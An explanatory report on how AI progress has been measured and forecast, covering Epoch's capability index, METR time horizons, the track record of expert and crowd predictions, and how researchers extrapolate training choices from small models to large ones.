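Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark make it possible to put the two on a common scale. In an invented example, a is 1 for both benchmarks. An old model scores 27 percent on the easy benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. A second model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, two units above its difficulty, and 12 percent on the hard one, two units below. A new model scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, one unit above its difficulty. The second model is therefore three units ahead of the old one, and the new model is three units ahead of the second. This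 puts the new model six units ahead of the old one, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80.

Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. The overall rate since April 2024 is higher than either because it also includes the jump in scores from non-reasoning to reasoning models.

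A straight line through two of these scores, from o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the series, to GPT-5 in August 2025, gives a forecast of 162.4 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that month and scored 162.5. The close match is partly luck, since a line that starts from o1, three months after o1-mini, gives 159.6, but either forecast would have been useful.

A forecaster who drew a line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 would have predicted only 136 points for June 2026. GPT-4's score is uncertain, but using the lowest score in its range raises the forecast only to 144. The reasoning models that broke this trend arrived three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

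### The speed-up of 2024 and the exception

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve to find out whether progress had sped up. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test. It did this for the capability index, METR's horizons, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks and the WeirdML benchmark.

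On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. WeirdML tests whether a model can write working programs for unusual machine learning problems within five attempts and without outside tools. Epoch suggests the reason is that developers haven't used much reinforcement learning to train models for work under such tight limits. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of slope could have gone unnoticed.

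The exception matters because the other three measures are mostly programming and mathematics. Developers deliberately trained models for both, and a program can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to check.

Progress on WeirdML has been steady and fairly fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into time horizons, measured by how long tasks take humans, and finds that the horizon doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's figures for these two models are about 4 minutes and 12 hours. The two sets of tasks give very different horizons for the same model, but the growth rates are fairly similar.

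### Do these scales have a unit?

An increase of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has a unit like this. If one pupil gets six questions right on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that she is 50 percent better. Likewise, a point on Epoch's index may represent a different amount of improvement at 130 than at 160.

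The distances between models on the index depend on the formula used to calculate it. In the invented example above, the new model's lead over the second one would shrink from 3 units to 1.5 if the hard benchmark separated models twice as sharply. Epoch estimates this sharpness from the data, which requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. If that assumption is wrong, the index can show a change in the models' ability when only the tests have changed.

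Lewis suspects that this happened in 2024. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models, and they seem to separate models more sharply than older ones. METR's collection also joins very short tasks to longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. If so, both measures would bend upwards even if the models improved steadily, and their agreement about 2024 would be weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML is a single benchmark with no such join, so its straight line fits both this explanation and Epoch's.

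Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't necessarily double its ability, even though time is measured in constant units. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement between these two models, released less than three months apart, would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. Lewis suggests instead that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Exponential growth in the horizon could then reflect steady growth in ability.

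Nguyen and Fithian found a related irregularity when they estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI separately from their length. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult. Models could therefore get from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A forecaster can often manage without a natural unit, though. Suppose the best horizons in four successive years are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. A forecaster can extend the pattern to 16 hours in the fifth year whether they see it as accelerating growth in hours or as steady doubling. Human time also has a meaning outside the tests, so a manager can understand an eight-hour task without knowing any statistics. Nguyen and Fithian call this link to an external scale the key idea of METR's chart.

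Lewis's objection therefore weakens the claim that progress doubled in speed in 2024 more than it weakens a forecast that models will pass 80 hours by a given date. The forecast still depends on the choice of scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Past results may favour one scale, but only later results can show whether the trend stays straight on it.

### Three checks from the past year

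In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations in April. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A forecaster extrapolating the trend would have expected a model this good at exploitation in about November.

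The result on METR's general measure was much less surprising. If the horizon had doubled every three and a half months from Opus 4.5's five hours, it would have reached about 13 hours by April, and METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. A model can be close to the trend in software work overall but far ahead of it in the skill that most worries a government.

Google DeepMind used its internal capability index to check whether AI is speeding up its own development. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment by the organisation. OpenAI's loss had begun to fall much faster earlier in the year, so a trend at one company is a poor guide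 to another's.

DeepMind's steady trend is reassuring for forecasters who extrapolate, but it has the weakness Lewis describes. A company that changes its tests as models improve can make the trend in its own index look more or less steady, and outsiders can't check for this. The company's explanations also differ. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

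The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

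At the start there was no earlier score to extrapolate from. Even now the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Adding the same number of percentage points over the next 13 months gives 80 percent. An S-shaped curve through the same two scores gives 95 percent, and multiplying by the same factor gives an impossible 680 percent. Much of the recent rise also comes from one model, since Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at only about 21 percent.

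### Why a trend line doesn't name a new ability

Trend lines have worked best for predicting average performance over many tasks, about a year ahead, while developers kept improving models in much the same way. One example is the line through the early reasoning models on Epoch's index. Trend lines failed when reasoning models arrived, and the trend in exploiting software flaws predicted Mythos Preview's level of ability seven months later than the model reached it.

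Even an accurate forecast of a model's average ability is little help in predicting which particular tasks it can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. An exact forecast of its horizon would not have shown which tasks belonged to each group.

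A new kind of ability is even harder to predict, because there are no past results to extrapolate from. When a collection of tasks becomes too easy for models, testers usually add longer or harder versions of similar tasks, which continues the existing trend. If they add a different kind of task, they have only one result, which isn't enough to show a trend.

METR did this in November by including work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, they designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Future models may design useful tests next year or much later, but nobody can estimate the date by extrapolating from a single result of zero.

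## How accurate expert and crowd forecasts have been

When there is no trend to extend, people can still forecast by weighing whatever else they know. Since 2021, several groups have asked AI researchers, professional forecasters and volunteers for numerical predictions about AI, and many of these can now be checked. People have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Their predictions about AI's effects in the wider world have a more mixed record, and some of the most famous gave dates that were too early.

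### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group offered prize money to forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, for predicting the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests on which the best system then scored 6.9 percent. The third tested whether a program could recognise pictures altered to fool it, and the fourth used videos.

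The first results appeared in Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022):

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters also gave probabilities for other scores, and they assigned almost no chance to scores as high as the actual results on MATH and MMLU. Their forecasts were therefore overconfident as well as too low.

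The MATH forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high instead of too low if Google had published its Minerva result a day later. Minerva, a language model with further training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, scored 50.3 percent, and Google published it on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7 percent.

Hypermind's forecasters may not have tried very hard, and its website limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50 percent by 2026. Steinhardt himself thought in 2021 that Hypermind's forecast of just over 50 percent by 2025 was too optimistic.

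### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a larger contest in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled. The AI questions among them included these four:

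| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25. The superforecasters gave a probability of 0.023 on this question, so they scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84.

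A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but they aren't independent errors, because anyone who underrated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than someone who simply assumed that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. Such assumptions work well for rare events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the assumption that the trend would continue.

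The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and experts expected 60 times as much.

The institute had hoped to learn whose warnings about the distant future to trust, but it found no relation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much.

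### The survey for 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. AI Digest, a website about AI, asked its followers to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were more optimistic about progress than most people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

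| Measure | When asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research (RE-Bench; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Finding and exploiting security flaws (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
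| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was easier to make than its striking accuracy in the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 reached 24 percent at around the time the survey opened. Forecasters who knew this already knew about the most surprising part of the progress.

On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would hide high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training.

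The revenue forecast was the worst underestimate. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was based on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had known this and assumed revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

### The expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, who answer new questions every month. Several of their forecasts are already out of date.

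In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, because the section had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. As one reader pointed out, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

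*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) records another forecast that was nearly reached while the survey was still open. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

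Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI and joined the panel in August 2025, expected more progress than most members but still underestimated it. He predicted scores on FrontierMath of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports actual scores of 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Part of that rise may come from corrections to the test. In June 2026 its makers fixed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

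Nobody can score the longest forecasts yet. One of the AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 put general AI more than 50 years away. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists and, assuming they do, expected that agreement by 2050.

### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

The Millennium Prize Problems were a particularly clear target for forecasters. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of these seven famous problems. By 2025, people had solved only one.

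VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to be able to solve a problem of this kind in 27 years, and to prove theorems good enough for a top journal in 22. According to Todd, a similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 put solving such a problem at about 2054. That is about four years later than the 2023 estimate, even though the models had improved between the surveys.

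The expert panel was less pessimistic. Its median member gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30 percent or less and another quarter gave 81 percent or more (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) drew only 17 forecasters, whose median forecast was December 2035.

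AI's ability to solve open problems in mathematics improved suddenly in 2026. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked how many of a list of unsolved research problems AI would have solved by 1 May 2026, and the answer was at most one. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the turning point to about two weeks later, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium question about the flow of fluids. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, soon signed a declaration protesting at how AI companies were treating their subject. The declaration begins by acknowledging that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields (Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment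 of AI in Mathematics*).

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how much the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day.

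Most people's forecasts may have been worse than their official scores suggest. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains that he gave a 2 percent chance for 2027 because the Clay Institute accepts a solution only two years after publication. A solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so his forecast will probably earn an excellent Brier score even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Todd, who had said 7 percent by December 2027, calls that forecast "woefully off", which is a fairer judgment of what people expected AI to be able to do.

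The wording also matters for the Metaculus question, which requires an AI system that works independently. Alpöge guided Claude's search, so the Riemann proof may not count. Ajeya Cotra had a similar problem judging her January 2026 prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she decided within months that the prediction had failed, but found the case more ambiguous when she checked.

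Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland wondered whether this was hype. A rival company beat DeepMind to solving one, but Hassabis's date was only a few months off.

### Predictions that came too early

Other company leaders have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five. The only one that succeeded was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other four failed. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists unnecessary by 2021, Dario Amodei that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end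 of 2025, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The ledger's editors choose the most attention-grabbing claims, so its success rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. Some of the failed predictions were mainly wrong about timing. Agents have since become much better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. Hinton's prediction has held up worst, because reading scans well turned out to be only part of a radiologist's job.

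As a rough correction, Todd suggests expecting what company leaders promise within six months to take six to 18 months. He found that most forecasters, himself included, had correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. The big exception was revenue, which grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in that scenario.

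### Why people make the same mistakes

Progress looks slower than it is when scores are low. A model that gets 6.9 percent of questions right has odds of about 0.074 right answers for each wrong one. The forecasters' prediction of 12.7 percent for MATH would have roughly doubled those odds, but the actual result multiplied them by nearly 14. Doubling the odds raises a score of 1 percent to only 2, but a score of 33 percent to 50, so steady improvement is easy to miss until scores have already risen substantially. Todd lists this among his own errors. Researchers also tend to build new benchmarks that current models fail, so forecasters usually start from low scores, where progress is hardest to see.

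Forecasters tend to stay near the current score. Hypermind plotted current results next to its questions, and one participant suspected that this lowered the predictions of less informed forecasters. Anchoring is reasonable when a quantity changes slowly, but it works badly for a test that few people have tried to solve, because the current score may mostly reflect a lack of effort. When forecasters considered the MATH benchmark in 2021, researchers had published little beyond results from fine-tuning GPT-2 and giving GPT-3 a few examples.

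New methods caused most of the largest misses. Minerva, which combined step-by-step reasoning with training on mathematical text, scored higher than forecasters expected, and reasoning models later did the same on FrontierMath. Forecasters can't easily identify such a method in advance, but they can allow for the chance that someone will find one.

The chance that a record will rise is higher than it feels, because benchmark forecasts are usually about the best result by anyone. If five independent ideas each have a 30 percent chance of raising the record, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. Steinhardt noticed this in his own work. He had listed several ways MATH scores could rise and expected only some of them to happen, but most did.

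Replacing workers requires many things to go right together. A product that depends on five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, has only a 33 percent chance overall. Mayland applied this reasoning to driverless taxis, which provided 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. He forecast 2.2 percent for 2027, below the median expert's 7.3 percent, because companies have to build the cars and win approval in one city after another. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Revenue can grow faster than AI replaces workers, because it requires only that some customers find the product worth buying.

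Averaging many forecasts doesn't fix these errors, because it only cancels mistakes that differ from person to person. If nearly everyone starts from the same low score and has never heard of the next training method, the median will also be too low.

### Who did better

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year of his contest. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle of what he expected. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did or slightly better, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a ranking, and he had to judge the tournament partly by Metaculus forecasts for 2024 because the results weren't in. But the tournament's later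 scoring also put experts ahead of superforecasters on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad.

He listed the known ways of improving a model and estimated how much each would add. He estimated that combining Minerva's techniques with DeepMind's Chinchilla would already have given about 74.2 percent on MMLU. Hypermind's median forecast for the following June was lower, at 72.5 percent. Even so, he did not account for larger models also training on more data, an important source of progress.

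Keeping up with the news also helped forecasters. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the MATH score would be above 55 percent in 2024. Minerva's score of 50 percent was published at about that time, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts sharply in the final round. The experts were more likely to have seen the result in time.

In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other respondents but were no more accurate. Effort may have mattered more than such expectations. In 2022, Steinhardt thought, based on informal conversations, that AI researchers were even worse at forecasting than professional forecasters. He changed his mind after seeing the forecasts researchers gave when asked for formal probabilities and offered a small reward.

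AI systems have become good forecasters themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI programs by only 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. A team of all 274 programs lost to the professionals by 12 points, so choosing good forecasters before averaging their predictions made far more difference than adding more forecasters.

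## How researchers work when theory cannot tell them the result

Theory rarely tells a developer which of two training methods will work better, and forecasts are usually too general to help. Researchers therefore try both methods on small models and use the better one to train the large model. However, the ranking of the two methods sometimes reverses in larger models.

### From a small test to a large run

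Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing repeated web pages from the training text improves a model. She trains one small model on the original text and another on the text without the repeats, keeping everything else the same. If she also changed the learning rate, she couldn't tell which change had caused a difference in performance.

She then repeats the runs with several random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe differ by chance. Suppose three runs on the old text end at losses of 3.262, 3.268 and 3.274, and one run on the new text ends at 3.264. That is lower than the old average of 3.268, but one of the old runs did better, so the gain may be luck. Three new runs that all ended below 3.250 would be much more convincing.

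Next she repeats the comparison at two or three larger sizes. If the gain stays at 0.02 each time, she has some reason to expect it in the large model. If it shrinks from 0.03 to 0.02 to 0.01, it may soon disappear. She can also fit a loss curve to each method and extend both curves. The developer commits to the large run only after these checks.

Researchers can be tempted to skip steps, especially repeat runs. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and 20 AI models worked on a set of eight research problems, with 40 hours of processor time for each attempt. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. They typically made one change per experiment. Claude Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together and rarely repeated an experiment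 with a new random seed. Yet the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempts to reach the same scores. Scoring in these problems was quick and had little noise, so careless statistics probably did less harm than they would in frontier research.

### Copying settings from a small model to a large one

A comparison is fair only if each model trains with suitable settings. The learning-rate recipe from learning mechanics helps researchers find these settings for large models. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with sums of random numbers.

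The sum of *n* random numbers, each about 1 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, is typically about √n in size. That is 10 for 100 numbers and 100 for 10,000. Suppose a network of width *n* adds up *n* such numbers and works best when the sum, times some multiplier, is about 1. The best multiplier is 0.1 for a network of width 100 and 0.01 for one of width 10,000, so an engineer who copied it from the narrow network to the wide one would set it ten times too high. But if the engineer writes the multiplier as α/√n, the best α is 1 for both networks, so the engineer can find it on the narrow one and use it on the wide one.

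Real networks need a different learning-rate rule for each kind of layer. When engineers make a network 16 times as wide and train it with Adam, a common training method, they divide the learning rate of the middle layers by 16 but keep the input layer's the same. If they lowered both, the wide network would barely learn how to represent words.

Yang and colleagues searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The new model had a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as the original GPT-3 model twice its size. The comparison with the rerun was flawed because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and the new model used more precise arithmetic. But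 in smaller experiments on translation, copying the settings without the rule for transferring them made training fail completely.

The rule doesn't cover settings that stop a model from memorising its training examples, because these depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, and new data may need new settings. Yang and colleagues derived the rule from theory but couldn't explain why the method is so useful. The small network has to be large enough to share the large one's best settings, yet it predicts text much less well, which they called a theoretical puzzle.

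### How often small models pick the right data

Developers also use small models to choose training text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice. They prepared 25 collections of text that differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered for repeated or low-quality pages. On each collection they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, making 1,050 models in all. They compared every pair of collections by the models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

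Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection of training data for the billion-parameter model in about 80 percent of pairs, whereas guessing would get 50 percent. Each small model took roughly 2 percent of the large model's compute. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several small sizes, but for the same compute none did better than ranking the collections at a single size. Cases where one collection overtakes another as models grow were hard to distinguish from noise, although a curve can in principle predict them. On most tests, the standard deviation in scores among billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed could be as high as 2 percentage points.

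The choice of test mattered a lot. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the full compute already gave useful rankings. On BoolQ, even models trained with nearly the full compute hardly did. Small models almost never solve programming problems, so their accuracy on two programming tests was useless for choosing data. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer instead, the share of correct data choices rose to about 80 percent. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

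In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to comparing data collections using the same training settings for every collection at a given model size. In companies, one team recommends a collection and another then tunes the settings to suit it. The researchers compared 23 collections and tuned the large models separately for each. When the small models used an ordinary learning rate, the rank correlation between the small and large models' orderings of the collections was below 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. In one case, slightly increasing the small model's learning rate reversed which of two versions of the same collection looked better.

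A formula for a single training step shows how this can happen:

change in loss ≈ −ηg + ½η²c

Here η is the learning rate, g measures how useful the direction of the step is, and c measures how much the curvature of the loss reduces the benefit of large steps. In an invented example, one collection has g = 2.0 and c = 10, and another has g = 1.8 and c = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0195 and the second by 0.0178. At 0.1, the second lowers it more, by 0.16 compared with 0.15 for the first.

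Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend training small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that curvature hardly matters. This makes the small models worse at predicting text but better at ranking the collections, with correlations above 0.92. Their proof that the method works covers only a much simplified kind of network. Their largest models, like DataDecide's, had about a billion parameters, so neither study shows how reliable the choices are for a frontier model.

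### Training methods that lose their lead

An optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon, a newer alternative, adjusts whole tables of parameters together. Researchers have often claimed that their new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the amount of text given by Hoffmann's rule. On small models, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They then fitted formulas to predict the best settings for the largest models.

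Researchers measured an optimizer's speed by how much training text it needed to reach a given loss. If AdamW needs 130 billion tokens to reach a loss that Muon reaches with 100 billion, Muon has a speed-up of 1.3. No optimizer had a speed-up above about 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the largest was only about 1.1. At that size, Muon averaged 67.0 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.2 percent for AdamW.

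Many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a recipe that several research groups had copied from GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Other groups had compared optimizers partway through training. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that this can make the wrong optimizer look better, because the loss curves may cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

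The researchers extended the trend in Muon's shrinking speed-up and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But a speed-up can shrink because the optimizer helps large models less, or because its settings are further from the best ones in large models. The researchers had used a full search at 1.2 billion parameters to check their predicted settings for AdamW, but not for Muon or any other optimizer.

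Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out rules for copying the settings of Muon and two similar optimizers to larger models. With these rules, the speed-up stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it quickly vanished when the rules were wrong. Small errors in the settings matter because the loss falls slowly with compute. They estimate that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in compute.

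Later results suggest that the forecast for 7-billion-parameter models was too pessimistic about this family of optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again reports a gain of only about 10 percent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20 to 30 percent for a modified version. At 8 billion parameters, a model trained with the modified version ended with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW. The comparison doesn't test the forecast directly, because the optimizer had changed and the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

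Training on less data doesn't always take less time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers a type of model used to generate images, with up to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its advantage per training step, but each step took longer, which cancelled some or all of the gain.

### Guessing the result without running the experiment

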